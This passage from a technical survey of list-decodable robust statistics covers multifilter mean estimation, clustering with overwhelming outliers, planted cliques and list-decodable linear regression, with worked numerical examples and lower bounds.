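The earlier methods all required most of the data to be inliers. At α = 3/4, where a single answer is possible, Lai and colleagues (2016) achieved an error of order σ√log d from about d points, assuming bounded fourth moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) achieved an error of order σ, but needed Gaussian inliers and about d³ points. The new algorithm has an error of order σ, needs only about d points, and assumes only bounded variance. However, unlike the earlier bounds, its error bound does not shrink to zero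 as α approaches 1.

The algorithm can also cluster data from a mixture, by treating each component in turn as the inliers. It places nearly all the points of each component near an accurate centre if the components' means are at least about σ/√α apart, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the smallest component's share of the data. The best efficient methods for data with few or no outliers needed a separation of about σ√k for k components. The two requirements are the same when the components are equal in size, but if the smallest of five components has 1% of the data, the algorithm needs a separation of about 10σ, while those methods needed about 2.2σ. The algorithm may also split one component into several clusters, which is hard to avoid because an adversary can put a false cluster right next to a real one.

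The third application is the planted partition, a random network of n vertices with hidden groups. A directed edge runs from one vertex to another with probability a/n if both are in the same group and b/n otherwise, with b < a. Corrupted vertices belong to no group and can have any outgoing edges. Each vertex's outgoing edges form a row of n zeros and ones. All the rows in a group have the same mean, whose entries are a/n for vertices in the group and b/n for the rest. The algorithm estimates this mean row and assigns a vertex to the group if the vertex's entry in the estimate is at least the midpoint of a/n and b/n.

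Each wrongly assigned vertex adds at least (a − b)²/(4n²) to the squared error of the estimated row. The theorem limits the total squared error to order a·log(2/α)/(α²n), so the number of wrong vertices is at most of order n·a·log(2/α)/(α²(a − b)²). The result is useful only if this number is well below αn, the size of the group, which requires

(a − b)²/a ≫ log(2/α)/α³

If b is half of a, the average number of edges per vertex must therefore be of order log(2/α)/α³. The best efficient methods for uncorrupted networks needed order 1/α². For ten equal groups, these are about 3,000 and 100 edges, ignoring constants. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that an exhaustive search could handle the corrupted vertices with order log(2/α)/α², or about 300. Much of the gap is therefore due to the efficient algorithm, not the adversary.

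### What convexity excludes

The algorithm requires convex losses, which excludes neural networks because their loss is not a convex function of the weights. The list theorem also requires strong convexity, so it does not apply to linear regression, where the squared error of a single point does not change when w moves at right angles to that point's attributes. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, and independently Raghavendra and Yau, later gave list-decodable algorithms for regression, according to *List Learning with Attribute Noise*.

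Without strong convexity, the algorithm still returns the small ellipsoid, and for some losses a single verified data point is enough to choose a good answer within it. But the guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Charikar and colleagues call it "essentially vacuous" for linear classification with the logistic loss. Setting w to zero treats both labels as equally likely and gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, while the theorem's bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√α, which is more than 1 whenever α is below 1/2.

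Even for means, the algorithm cannot benefit from inliers with thinner tails, since S reflects only their variance. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that an error of order σα^(−1/k) is possible when the kth moments are bounded. At α = 0.01, that is about 3.2σ for k = 4 instead of 10σ for k = 2, but their proof again relies on an exhaustive search. Chen and colleagues point out that a rough list also limits the benefit of verified points, because the entry selected with them is still rough. Charikar and colleagues noted that filters, then used only when most of the data were inliers, seemed to remove outliers more tightly than their own method.

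### Later progress on planted cliques

Researchers have since greatly improved the network result in its densest case, the clique, which is a set of vertices in which every two are connected. Suppose a network of n vertices contains a clique of k vertices, each clique member is connected to each outsider with probability 1/2, and an adversary chooses all the edges between outsiders. The learner must again return a list, ideally of about n/k cliques.

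This corresponds to a planted partition with a = n, b = n/2 and α = k/n, so the condition for partitions requires k to be at least of order n^(2/3)(log n)^(1/3). Buhai, Kothari and Steurer (2022), in *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique*, showed that the kind of spectral relaxation used until then fails when k is below about n^(2/3). Their larger convex programs find cliques of size n^(1/2+ε) in time n^(O(1/ε)). Steinhardt had already proved that when k is below order √n, no method, however long it runs, can produce a list of order n/k candidates that is sure to contain the clique.

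Błasiok and Buhai (2024), in *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property*, replaced the convex programs with a simple greedy algorithm that runs in time of order n^2.872 and needs k to be of order √n·log²n. This is a clear improvement in theory, but ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, √n·log²n is smaller than n^(2/3) only for networks of more than about 10²⁰ vertices. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reduces the requirement to order √(n log n). For a million vertices, that is about 3,700, compared with 10,000 for n^(2/3).

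Substituting a = n, b = n/2 and α = k/n into the condition that Steinhardt and colleagues derived for exhaustive search gives the same size. For cliques, an efficient algorithm can therefore now do about as well as their search. The size is also close to √n, below which no efficient algorithm is known even when the rest of the network is random. This agrees with Charikar and colleagues' 2017 suggestion that a hidden structure may become recoverable against an adversary at about the same point where efficient algorithms can recover it from random data.

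## Estimating a mean by repeatedly splitting the data

A filter removes outliers step by step. It only has to find the direction in which the data vary most, which takes much less computation than solving a semidefinite program. The original filter requires most of the data to be inliers, but the multifilter extends it to data that are mostly outliers by splitting the dataset whenever the inliers could be in more than one place.

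### Filtering with a clean majority

Suppose that 90% of a million points come from a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, and that an adversary draws the other 10% from the same Gaussian shifted by 10 in one direction. No single outlier stands out, because a shifted point typically lies 100.5 from the inliers' mean, compared with 100 for an inlier, and these distances vary by about 0.7. But together the outliers move the average of all the points by 1 and raise the variance in the shifted direction from 1 to 10. A filter uses this excess variance as follows.

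1. Find the direction in which the points vary most.
2. If the variance there is about what the inliers alone would produce, stop and return the mean of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction, remove or down-weight those unexpectedly far from the median, and return to step 1.

In the example, the median in the shifted direction is about 0.14, so discarding every point more than 5 from that median removes almost all the outliers and hardly any inliers.

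Stopping in step 2 is safe because outliers cannot move the mean without adding variance. If the inliers' mean is a distance D from the mean of all the points, the variance along the line through the two means is at least αD²/(1 − α). So if the variance is at most 1 in every direction, D is at most √((1 − α)/α). This bound is 1/3 for α = 0.9, 2 for α = 0.2 and about 10 for α = 0.01.

When most of the data are corrupted, step 2 therefore still gives a usable bound, but step 3 fails because the median may be far from the inliers. With the five equal clusters around 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, the filter would first remove the clusters at 0 and 80, either of which could be the inliers.

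### Splitting when the inliers could be on either side

Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced the multifilter in 2017 for Gaussian inliers. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, 2020) extended it to any inliers with bounded variance. The following description of the 2020 version assumes the data are scaled so that the inliers' variance is at most 1 in every direction.

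1. Project the points onto the direction in which they vary most. Let I be the interval that remains after cutting off a share α/8 of the points at each end.
2. Compute the variance of the points inside an interval with the same centre as I and twice its width. If it exceeds C·log²(2/α), where C is a large constant, go to step 4.
3. If the variance of all the points is below 2C·log²(2/α), return their mean as a candidate. Otherwise, reduce each point's weight in proportion to its squared distance from I, so that the farthest point drops to zero, and return to step 1.
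4. Choose a position t and a distance R. Put the points above t − R in one subset and the points below t + R in another, and run the whole procedure on both. Drop any subset whose total weight is less than αn/2.

Step 3 reduces weights gradually because inliers with bounded variance can include a few extreme points. Almost all Gaussian inliers lie within a distance of order √log(1/α) from I, so the 2017 version could delete all points farther away.

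The two subsets in step 4 overlap in a band of width 2R. If the true mean is above t, the upper subset contains every inlier within R of it, and if the true mean is below t, the lower subset does. The choice of t and R must satisfy two rules:

- The squares of the two subsets' sizes must add up to no more than the square of the original size.
- Each subset must leave out at least a share 48·log₂(2/α)/R² of the points.

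Take 1,000 points with α = 0.2 in five clusters of 200, now centred on 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400, each with standard deviation 1. Let t = 200 and R = 50. The upper subset contains the points above 150, which come from the clusters at 200, 300 and 400. The lower subset contains the points below 250, which come from the clusters at 0, 100 and 200. Each subset has 600 points, and 600² + 600² = 720,000 is less than 1,000². Each leaves out 40% of the points, while the second rule requires only 6.4%. If the inliers are the cluster at 0, their share rises from 20% to 33% in the lower subset, and the upper subset contains none of them. If they are the cluster at 200, both subsets contain all of them.

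Each group of 600 can then split into two groups of 400 that share their middle cluster, and each group of 400 can split into two single clusters. This produces eight candidates, one each for the clusters at 0 and 400 and two each for the clusters at 100, 200 and 300.

The second rule limits the loss of inliers in at least one branch. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction 2/R² of the inliers lie more than R from their mean, so the subset in that branch loses inliers at most 1/(24·log₂(2/α)) times as fast as it loses points overall, or about 1/80 as fast when α = 0.2. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a similar bound for the down-weighting in step 3. They conclude that some sequence of branches leads to an accurate candidate while losing at most a quarter of the inliers.

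The first rule limits the number of branches. The squared sizes of the final subsets add up to at most n², and each subset has a weight of at least αn/2, so there are at most 4/α² of them, or 100 for α = 0.2. A rule that limited the sum of the sizes to n would allow only 2/α subsets but would forbid overlap.

The constants in the proof are too large for the original example. With clusters only 20 apart, no choice of t and R satisfies both rules. With C as large as the proof requires, the algorithm would return a single candidate, the overall mean of 40. This is consistent with the theorem because its error bound contains an unstated constant. A practical version would need much smaller constants, and the proof would not cover it.

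### Why so few candidates remain after merging

The list can have up to 4/α² candidates, many of which may be almost identical. Diakonikolas and colleagues shorten it by going through it once and keeping a candidate only if it is far enough from every one already kept. The following counting argument shows that few can remain.

Suppose that a group of at least αn points supports each kept candidate, and that these groups may overlap. In any direction, at most a fraction α/10 of each group lies more than ρ from its candidate. Any two candidates are more than 2ρ apart.

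If we project the points onto the line through two candidates, no point can be within ρ of both, so every point that the two groups share is unusually far from at least one candidate. The groups can therefore share at most α/10 of the first group plus α/10 of the second.

Let n = 1,000 and α = 0.2, and suppose there were six candidates, each with a group of 200 points. Any two groups share at most 4 + 4 = 8 points. The six groups have 1,200 members in total, and the 15 pairs of groups account for at most 15 × 8 = 120 repeats, so the groups contain at least 1,080 different points. Since there are only 1,000 points, six candidates are impossible. With larger groups, the count would exceed 1,000 by even more. For general α, the same argument shows that there are at most 2/α candidates.

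The candidates from the multifilter meet these conditions, up to constant factors, because a branch returns its mean only when its variance is at most of order log²(1/α). By Chebyshev's inequality, ρ then needs to be of order log(1/α)/√α. The error before merging is of the same order, so merging increases the best candidate's error by at most a constant factor.

### Faster algorithms

Finding the direction of greatest variance takes time of order nd, up to logarithmic factors. Each round sets at least one weight to zero, so a branch may need up to n rounds, and the total time is at most of order n²d/α². For d = 10,000, α = 0.2 and n = d/α = 50,000, that is about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would take about a week at a billion per second. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect far fewer rounds on realistic data, as researchers had found for ordinary filters, but they report no experiments.

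*List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020), which appeared at about the same time, removes the extra factor of n by using fast solvers for semidefinite programs. Its running time is nd times an unspecified power of 1/α, which matters for mixtures with many components, where α is small. In *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues reduced the time to order n^(1+c)·d for any fixed c > 0, with nearly optimal accuracy. They used this to cluster mixtures of well-separated groups, and describe the result as the first speedup for that problem in nearly two decades.

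*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) guarantees a list of at most 2/α entries by first dividing the data into pieces. If one piece contains all the inliers, they make up a larger share of it than of the whole dataset. For example, if α = 0.2 and 1,000 points are split into pieces of 600 and 400, the 200 inliers would make up 1/3 of the first piece or 1/2 of the second. The algorithm runs on each piece with that piece's share and discards any list longer than 2 divided by the share. The two lists then have at most six and four entries, or at most ten in total, which is 2/α.

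### Higher moments for Gaussian inliers

For Gaussian inliers, the optimal error is of order √log(1/α) rather than 1/√α. An algorithm that uses only variances cannot reach this error because, as calculated above, 1% of the points can lie 10 away from the overall mean even when the variance is 1 in every direction.

Such points are easier to detect with higher powers of the distance. If 1% of the points are 10 away from the mean, they contribute 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the average squared distance, which is no more than the usual value for a Gaussian. They contribute 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 to the average fourth power, whose usual value is 3. The 2017 multifilter by Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore checks whether any degree-s polynomial in the coordinates varies too much across the points, instead of checking directions.

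This is harder because the expected variance of such a polynomial depends on the unknown mean. If x comes from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, the variance of x is 1 whatever μ is, but the variance of x² is 2 + 4μ². A large variance of x² could therefore come from outliers or from a wrong guess about μ. To tell which, the algorithm rewrites the expected variance as a polynomial that is linear in each of several data points, then substitutes actual points one at a time. If the result jumps at some step, the points differ enough to justify splitting the data, and if it never jumps, the guess was good enough.

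The error with degree s is of order α^(−1/(2s)), ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on s. For α = 0.01, this expression equals 10, 3.2 and 2.2 for degrees 1, 2 and 3. However, the algorithm works with matrices that have about d^s rows and columns. For d = 10,000 and s = 2, that is about 100 million of each.

This requirement is probably unavoidable. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. To reach an error of order α^(−1/s), such an algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or averages so precise that estimating them from data takes d^Ω(s) samples. Most known methods of this kind are statistical query algorithms, but the bound does not cover every possible algorithm.

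With s of order log(1/α), the error falls to about log^(3/2)(1/α). *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) uses a later algorithm that reaches the optimal error of √log(1/α) with a similar amount of computation. The following table leaves out constant factors and, in some entries, logarithmic factors. All the lists have length of order 1/α, though the 2020 multifilter's list does so only after merging.

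| Method | Error | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inliers with variance at most σ²** | | | |
| Convex program of Charikar and colleagues | σ√(log(2/α)/α) | d/α | polynomial |
| 2020 multifilter of Diakonikolas and colleagues | σ·log(1/α)/√α | d/α | n²d/α² |
| *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* | σ/√α | d/α | nd·poly(1/α) |
| **Standard Gaussian inliers** | | | |
| 2017 multifilter of Diakonikolas and colleagues, fixed degree s | α^(−1/(2s)) | d^O(s)·poly(1/α) | (d/α)^O(s) |
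| The same with s of order log(1/α) | log^(3/2)(1/α) | (d/α)^O(log(1/α)) | (d/α)^O(log(1/α)) |
| Later algorithm used by Dmitriev and colleagues | √log(1/α) | (d/α)^O(log(1/α)) | (d/α)^O(log(1/α)) |

### A smaller error from a longer list

All these errors grow as α shrinks. Chen and colleagues avoid this for Gaussian inliers with their longer list, of length exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)) for an error of ε. Earlier proofs could not give such accuracy because they relied on finding a set of points that overlaps with the inliers and has similar statistics. The overlap might consist of only the most extreme inliers, whose mean can be far from the true mean.

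The new proof extends the first section's proof for widely separated means. It starts with l possible means that are consistent with the data and at least ε apart, and again assigns every location to the nearest mean, which gives each mean its own region. Let q_i be the share of the ith Gaussian that lies in the ith region. The regions do not overlap, and the ith holds at least αq_i of the data, so the q_i add up to at most 1/α.

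The earlier proof relied on each q_i being at least 1/2, but when the means are close together, the q_i can be tiny. If the means lie on a line with a spacing of 0.1, each region except the two at the ends is a strip of width 0.1 that holds only about 4% of its Gaussian. For α = 0.2, the q_i may add up to at most 5, so there can be about 100 such means. In high dimensions a mean can have close neighbours in many directions, which makes the regions much smaller. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the q_i still has to grow with l:

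1. They use the earlier result to divide the possible means among order 1/α balls with radius of order √log(1/α), and shift each ball so that its centre is the origin.
2. They draw a random point x from a standard Gaussian around the origin. Let p_i be the probability that the inner product of x with the ith mean is larger than with any other mean. The p_i add up to 1.
3. They shift the ith region so that its mean is at the origin. The shifted region then contains every x counted in p_i, and also every point within ε/2 of such an x.
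4. Widening a set by ε/2 increases its Gaussian probability by a factor that is larger for rarer sets. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which identifies half-spaces as the sets that grow most slowly, q_i is at least about p_i·exp(cε√log(1/p_i)) for a constant c.
5. If all the p_i equal 1/l, the q_i add up to at least exp(cε√log l). Since the sum cannot exceed 1/α, log l is at most of order log²(1/α)/ε².

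For a half-space with a probability of one in a million, widening it by 0.05 increases its probability by about 28%. The gain is small, but it applies to every region.

Step 5 would fail if a few means accounted for most of the probability. For example, if the p_i were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the bound on the sum would stay finite however many means there were. Sudakov's inequality rules out such a concentration. If l means are at least ε apart, the largest of their inner products with x must average at least order ε√log l, which is impossible if a few means within a bounded ball nearly always give the largest inner product. The p_i must therefore be spread widely enough for a similar calculation to work.

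Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that first filters the data using high-degree polynomials until it finds a subspace that nearly contains the true mean and whose dimension does not depend on d. It then searches a fine grid in that subspace for points around which some weighted share α of the data has nearly the same moments as a Gaussian.

For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, the paper's example values, the exponent in the list length is about 19,200 times an unspecified constant. If the constant were 1, the list would have about 10^8346 entries. An error of 0.1 would still need about 10⁸³ entries, and an error of 0.5 about 2,200. The running time is d^O(log L) plus a term doubly exponential in about log L, where L is the length of the list. The paper correctly calls this fully polynomial for constant α and ε, since the exponent of d does not depend on d, but for the example values that exponent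 would be in the thousands or more. The result shows what is possible in principle, and one could then use a trusted set to pick out an accurate entry, but the algorithm cannot be run at this accuracy.

### Groups smaller than the set of outliers

A list-decodable estimator can also separate a mixture by assigning each point to the nearest candidate in the list. For k equal groups of Gaussian points, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2017 that a polynomial-time algorithm recovers every group if their means are at least of order k^c apart, for any fixed c above zero. The best earlier result, from 2002, needed a separation of about k^(1/4). The method tolerates only a few outliers in addition to the groups.

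Dmitriev and colleagues study data in which outliers outnumber the members of some group. Suppose there are k groups, the ith group makes up a share w_i of the data, and outliers make up a share η. The learner knows only a lower bound w_low on the group shares. If w is the smallest w_i, the outliers can form η/w fake copies of that group, so a list needs about k + η/w entries to be sure of covering every group.

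An ordinary list-decodable estimator run with α = w_low treats every other group as outliers, so its guaranteed error is of order √log(1/w_low) even for the largest group. If the group means are at least of order √log(1/w_low) apart, the new method reduces the error for group i to order √log((w_i + η)/w_i), with a list of k + O(η/w_low) entries. This is the same error as if the data contained only that group and the outliers. A significantly smaller error would require a much longer list.

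For data with 12% outliers and seven groups whose shares range from 2% to 30%, the necessary list length falls from about 50 to about 13, ignoring constants. The error bound falls from 2.0 to 1.4 for the smallest group and from 2.0 to 0.6 for the largest. When the outliers are a tiny fraction of a group's size, then applying an ordinary robust estimator reduces that group's error almost in proportion to the outliers' share.

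The method first separates the groups:

1. Run a list-decodable estimator on all the data with α = w_low.
2. Around each candidate, form a small set of nearby points and a larger set with three times the radius.
3. Among the candidates whose larger set has at most twice as many points as the smaller one, choose the one with the most points in its small set. Save its larger set for the next stage and delete its small set from the data.
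4. Repeat until no suitable candidate remains, then save whatever is left as one more set.

If a small set contains a noticeable part of a group, the larger set contains nearly all of it, so deleting the small set does not lose the group. The factor of two prevents the saved sets from containing too many outliers in total.

The second stage runs the estimator on each saved set. The inliers' share of the set is unknown, so the method tries a range of possible shares. It keeps a candidate mean only if enough points lie near it to match the share that produced it, and merges candidates that are close together. In the example, the smallest group makes up 1/7 of a set that contains it and all the outliers, compared with 1/50 of the whole dataset.

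Dmitriev and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 synthetic points in 100 dimensions, with the seven groups and 12% outliers from the example. In one attack, the outliers formed three false clusters near the smallest group, each twice its size. In another, the false clusters lay along a line leading away from that group. In a third, the outliers were Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as all the clean data. They scored each method by the largest distance from any true mean to the nearest entry in its list.

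With lists of equal length, the new method had much smaller errors than the list-decodable estimator alone, which was based on the 2021 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues. The new method also did at least as well as k-means, which repeatedly moves k centres to the averages of the points nearest to them. But DBSCAN, a standard 1996 method that looks for dense regions, did about as well as the new method and ran faster, though it has no comparable guarantee. The results were similar when the groups had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

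In a second experiment, about 56% of the data were outliers, some in false clusters and some spread evenly. The rest came from three groups, two with 20% of the data each and one with 4.5%. As Dmitriev and colleagues lowered w_low from 0.2 to 0.02, the ordinary estimator's error grew for a large group next to a false cluster, while the new method's error stayed about the same, as the theory predicts.

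These tests are quite favourable to the new method. Its seven settings came from a search over about 250 configurations on the same kind of data, and a user without the true means could not tune it that way. The 100 runs for each attack all used one dataset, so the reported spread reflects only the algorithms' randomness, not how much the results would vary with new data.

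## Linear regression from single points and from batches

In linear regression, each example consists of d attributes x and a label y. The inliers follow an unknown linear rule, y = ⟨ℓ*, x⟩ plus noise with standard deviation σ, where ℓ* is a vector of d coefficients and ⟨ℓ*, x⟩ is the sum of the attributes weighted by those coefficients. A single inlier does not give a rough estimate of the answer, as it does in mean estimation, because it provides only one equation in d unknowns. Infinitely many rules fit it, even without noise.

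The outliers can also follow their own linear rules. With α = 0.2, five equal groups of examples may follow five different rules, so the list must again have five entries, by the same symmetry argument. RANSAC remains impractical with more than about ten attributes.

### Why the inliers must be spread out

Suppose a house's price depends on its floor area and on whether it has a garden. In a dataset of 1,000 houses, 200 have genuine prices, and 180 of those have no garden, so only the other 20 genuine prices reflect what a garden is worth. An adversary can fill the remaining 800 rows with 40 groups of 20 houses with gardens and price each group using a different false garden value. Each of the 41 garden values then fits exactly 200 houses, the 180 without gardens and 20 with them, so the list needs 41 entries instead of five.

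The feature vectors of the 180 houses lie in a hyperplane, a flat subset with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Rules that differ only in the value they assign to a garden give the same predictions everywhere on that hyperplane. Anti-concentration excludes such cases. A distribution is δ-anti-concentrated if, for every non-zero direction v, the probability that ⟨x, v⟩ = 0 is less than δ, so no hyperplane through the origin contains a share δ of the inliers.

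Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, proved that a list of order 1/α is possible if the inliers are α-anti-concentrated, at least when there is no noise and computing time is unlimited. They also proved that this condition is tight, since the list may need d entries if some hyperplanes contain exactly a fraction α of the inliers, even when the attributes are independent and uniform.

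Suppose, for example, that each of 10,000 attributes is a random whole number from 0 to 4, and that each label is too, unrelated to the attributes. Any given attribute equals the label in a fifth of the examples by chance. Within that fifth, the attributes are still uniform and independent, so these examples look exactly like clean data from the rule "the label equals this attribute". With α = 0.2, there are 10,000 equally good rules, and a list of five would almost certainly miss the right one.

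Each rule in this example uses a single attribute. Karmalkar and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable for uniform 0/1 attributes if the true rule's coefficients all have the same magnitude, because two rules can then agree on so many inliers only if they differ in just a few coefficients.

Gaussian attributes satisfy the condition for every positive δ, but noisy labels require a stronger version, in which few inliers may lie on or near any one hyperplane. About 8% of the points from a standard Gaussian lie within 0.1 of any hyperplane through the origin. Mean estimation requires only that the inliers not vary too much, but regression also requires them to vary enough in every direction.

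### Why a short list of rules exists

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 examples, with α = 0.2 and no noise, splits into groups of at least 200, each of which fits one rule exactly. There are at most five groups, so one of them contains at least 40 of the 200 inliers. That group's rule and the true rule give these 40 inliers the same labels. If the two rules were different, the 40 inliers would lie in a hyperplane, which would violate anti-concentration, so the group's rule must be the true one.

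Most datasets do not split so neatly. Listing every rule that fits at least 200 examples also fails, because an adversary can make the number of such rules grow exponentially with d. Karmalkar and colleagues instead use a probability distribution over sets of 200 examples, where each set must fit a single rule. Let W_i be the probability that a random set from this distribution contains example i. They choose the distribution that minimises the sum of the W_i², which spreads the probability over the examples as evenly as possible.

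A random set then contains at least 40 inliers on average, as in the neat split. If the average were lower, shifting a little probability to the set of all 200 inliers would make the sum smaller, so the distribution would not be the most even one. Without this requirement, the distribution could put all its probability on one set of outliers that follow a false rule.

Drawing 20/(α − δ) sets from the distribution and fitting a rule to each gives a list that contains the true rule with probability at least 99%. With enough Gaussian data, δ is close to zero, so about 100 sets suffice for α = 0.2.

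### The sum-of-squares algorithms

Finding the most even distribution is NP-hard in general. The sum-of-squares method replaces this problem with an easier one. Chen and colleagues describe the method as the standard way to turn a proof that a short list exists into an efficient algorithm. It starts from polynomial constraints that the true inliers satisfy. In these constraints, the variable w_i indicates whether example i belongs to the set, and ℓ is the rule that fits the set.

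- w_i² = w_i, so each w_i is 0 or 1.
- The w_i add up to αn.
- w_i(y_i − ⟨x_i, ℓ⟩) = 0, so the rule fits every example in the set.
- ‖ℓ‖² ≤ 1, which only fixes the scale.

A distribution over solutions would determine the average of every product of these variables, such as w₁w₂ or w₁ℓ₃. The algorithm looks for a table of such averages for products of at most D variables, where D is fixed. The table must be consistent with the constraints and give every squared polynomial it covers a nonnegative average. The algorithm finds it by solving a semidefinite program, which takes time n^O(D).

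The table may not correspond to any real distribution. A conclusion still holds for the table if it can be proved using only the constraints, the fact that squares are never negative, and polynomials of degree at most D. The argument about hyperplanes therefore needs a proof of this kind.

"Equal to zero" is not a polynomial condition, so Karmalkar and colleagues approximate it with a polynomial that equals 1 at zero and whose square has a small average over the inliers. Such polynomials exist for Gaussians and for other spherically symmetric distributions with tails thinner than exponential. With heavier tails, a few extreme inliers could make the average large. A good approximation needs a polynomial of high degree, which makes the algorithm very slow.

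Nobody can draw sets from a table of averages, so the algorithm extracts the rules in another way, which Karmalkar and colleagues call rounding by votes:

1. Compute the table for which the squared averages of the w_i have the smallest sum.
2. For each example i, divide the average of w_iℓ by the average of w_i. For a real distribution, the result would be the average rule over all the sets that contain example i.
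3. Draw on the order of 1/α examples, with probabilities proportional to the averages of the w_i, and return their results from step 2 as the list.

Anti-concentration ensures that, for a target error η, a randomly drawn inlier gives a rule within 2η of the true one at least half the time. Each draw selects an inlier with probability at least α, so it gives such a rule with probability at least α/2. For α = 0.2, 44 draws are enough for a 99% chance of getting at least one.

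In *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*, Raghavendra and Yau (2019) independently solved a similar program but extracted the rules differently. Their algorithm picks a data point, updates the table on the assumption that this point is an inlier, and repeats. After a few well-chosen points, the table describes essentially one rule, which the algorithm adds to the list.

Raghavendra and Yau's list has a length of order (‖ℓ*‖/σ)^log(1/α), which equals (1/α)^log(‖ℓ*‖/σ). This resembles the (1/α)^k candidates that come from drawing k points at random, except that k now depends on the noise instead of on d. For α = 1/4, ‖ℓ*‖ = 1 and σ = 10⁻⁷, they promise an error below 0.01 with a list of constant size, meaning that the size does not grow with d. With natural logarithms and no hidden constants, the formula gives about five billion entries for this example.

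### What the algorithms cost

The algorithm of Karmalkar and colleagues needs (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) examples and (d/α)^O(1/α⁸) time to come within 1/4 of a rule with ‖ℓ*‖ ≤ 1. Both are polynomial in d when α is fixed. But if the hidden constants are 1, the exponents at α = 0.2 are 625 and about 390,000. With ten attributes, the algorithm would then need 50⁶²⁵, or about 10¹⁰⁶², examples. RANSAC's 5^d draws would be fewer than the algorithm's steps for any problem with fewer than about four million attributes. Raghavendra and Yau's algorithm has similar requirements.

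Noise also limits accuracy. Karmalkar and colleagues guarantee an error of about σ/α plus the chosen η, while Raghavendra and Yau guarantee an error of order σ/α^(3/2). At α = 0.2, these bounds are about 5σ + η and 11σ, ignoring constant factors.

The running times also rise steeply as the target error η shrinks, because the exponents contain powers of 1/η. *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) reports that a later technique reduced this dependence to log(1/η). The paper also gives the first algorithm that recovers a noiseless rule exactly. This algorithm does not need a bound on ‖ℓ*‖ and withstands the stronger adversary who can also remove inliers, but its list is longer, of order α^(−poly(1/α)).

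### The statistical query lower bound

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* shows that, for Gaussian attributes, an exhaustive method needs only about d/α³ examples, or 1,250 for ten attributes and α = 0.2, to return a list of order 1/α with an error of order (σ/α)√log(1/α). In high dimensions, no method whose list size is polynomial in 1/α can reduce the error below order (σ/α)/√log(1/α). The difficulty must therefore be computational rather than due to a shortage of information, and the paper's main theorem gives evidence that it is unavoidable.

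Like the lower bound in the previous section, the theorem concerns statistical query algorithms, which include spectral methods, moment methods and local search. Each query is a function with values between −1 and 1, and the algorithm receives the function's average with an error of at most τ, called the tolerance. Estimating an average to within τ from real data takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, so a very small tolerance corresponds to a very large dataset.

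Suppose that the attributes are Gaussian, ‖ℓ*‖ ≤ 1, σ ≤ α, and d is large enough. To include a rule within 1/4 of the true one in its list, a statistical query algorithm must do at least one of the following:

- make a query with a tolerance of d^(−Ω(1/√α))/σ or smaller
- make at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries
- return a list of at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) rules

The proof constructs outliers that hide the true rule. Take a rule with ‖ℓ*‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1. Among inliers with the label 1, the position along ℓ* has a mean of about 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. This narrow peak would reveal the direction, so for each value of the label, the adversary adds outliers that make the mixture's moments along ℓ* match those of a standard Gaussian, up to a degree that grows as α shrinks. The data are already Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to ℓ*, so the matched moments are the same in all directions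 and only very high moments reveal ℓ*.

Hiding the rule this way takes a larger proportion of outliers among points whose labels are far from zero, eventually more than 1 − α. Inliers rarely have such labels, so the adversary can reach these proportions by moving a few outliers from common labels to rare ones.

Like the earlier bound, the theorem does not cover every algorithm, although under certain conditions it extends to those based on low-degree polynomials. It also becomes weaker as the noise shrinks and is vacuous when σ is zero.

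Even for statistical query algorithms, the gap between the lower bound and the known methods is large. At α = 0.2, 1/√α is about 2.2, whereas 1/α⁸ is about 390,000. The paper describes the match as qualitative, meaning that the exponent of d has to grow as α shrinks. The theorem does not rule out a far faster algorithm with a moderate exponent.

The hardness also depends on the outliers being adversarial. If the data are a mixture of k equal groups that follow well-separated rules, the running time of a 2020 algorithm by Diakonikolas and Kane grows only quasi-polynomially with k, slightly faster than any polynomial. The theorem implies that no statistical query algorithm could match this result by treating each group in turn as the inliers in a list-decodable problem.

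An earlier result suggests a similar difficulty in subspace recovery, where the inliers lie in an unknown s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. According to Raghavendra and Yau, Hardt and Moitra (2013) gave an algorithm that works when the share of inliers is at least s/d. For example, it can find a 20-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space when 20% of the points are inliers. If the unproven Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis is true, the problem is intractable below s/d without further assumptions about the points.

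Noiseless regression is the special case of subspace recovery in which the attributes and the label together lie in a subspace one dimension smaller than the full space. With 100 attributes, Hardt and Moitra's condition would require 99% inliers. The regression algorithms can work with far fewer because they assume much more about how the inliers are distributed.

### Several examples from each source

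The lower bound applies to examples that arrive one at a time. In crowdsourcing, sensor networks and federated learning (in which many devices contribute to one model), each source often supplies several examples, which form a batch. With batches, α is the share of honest sources, as in the first section's split by source.

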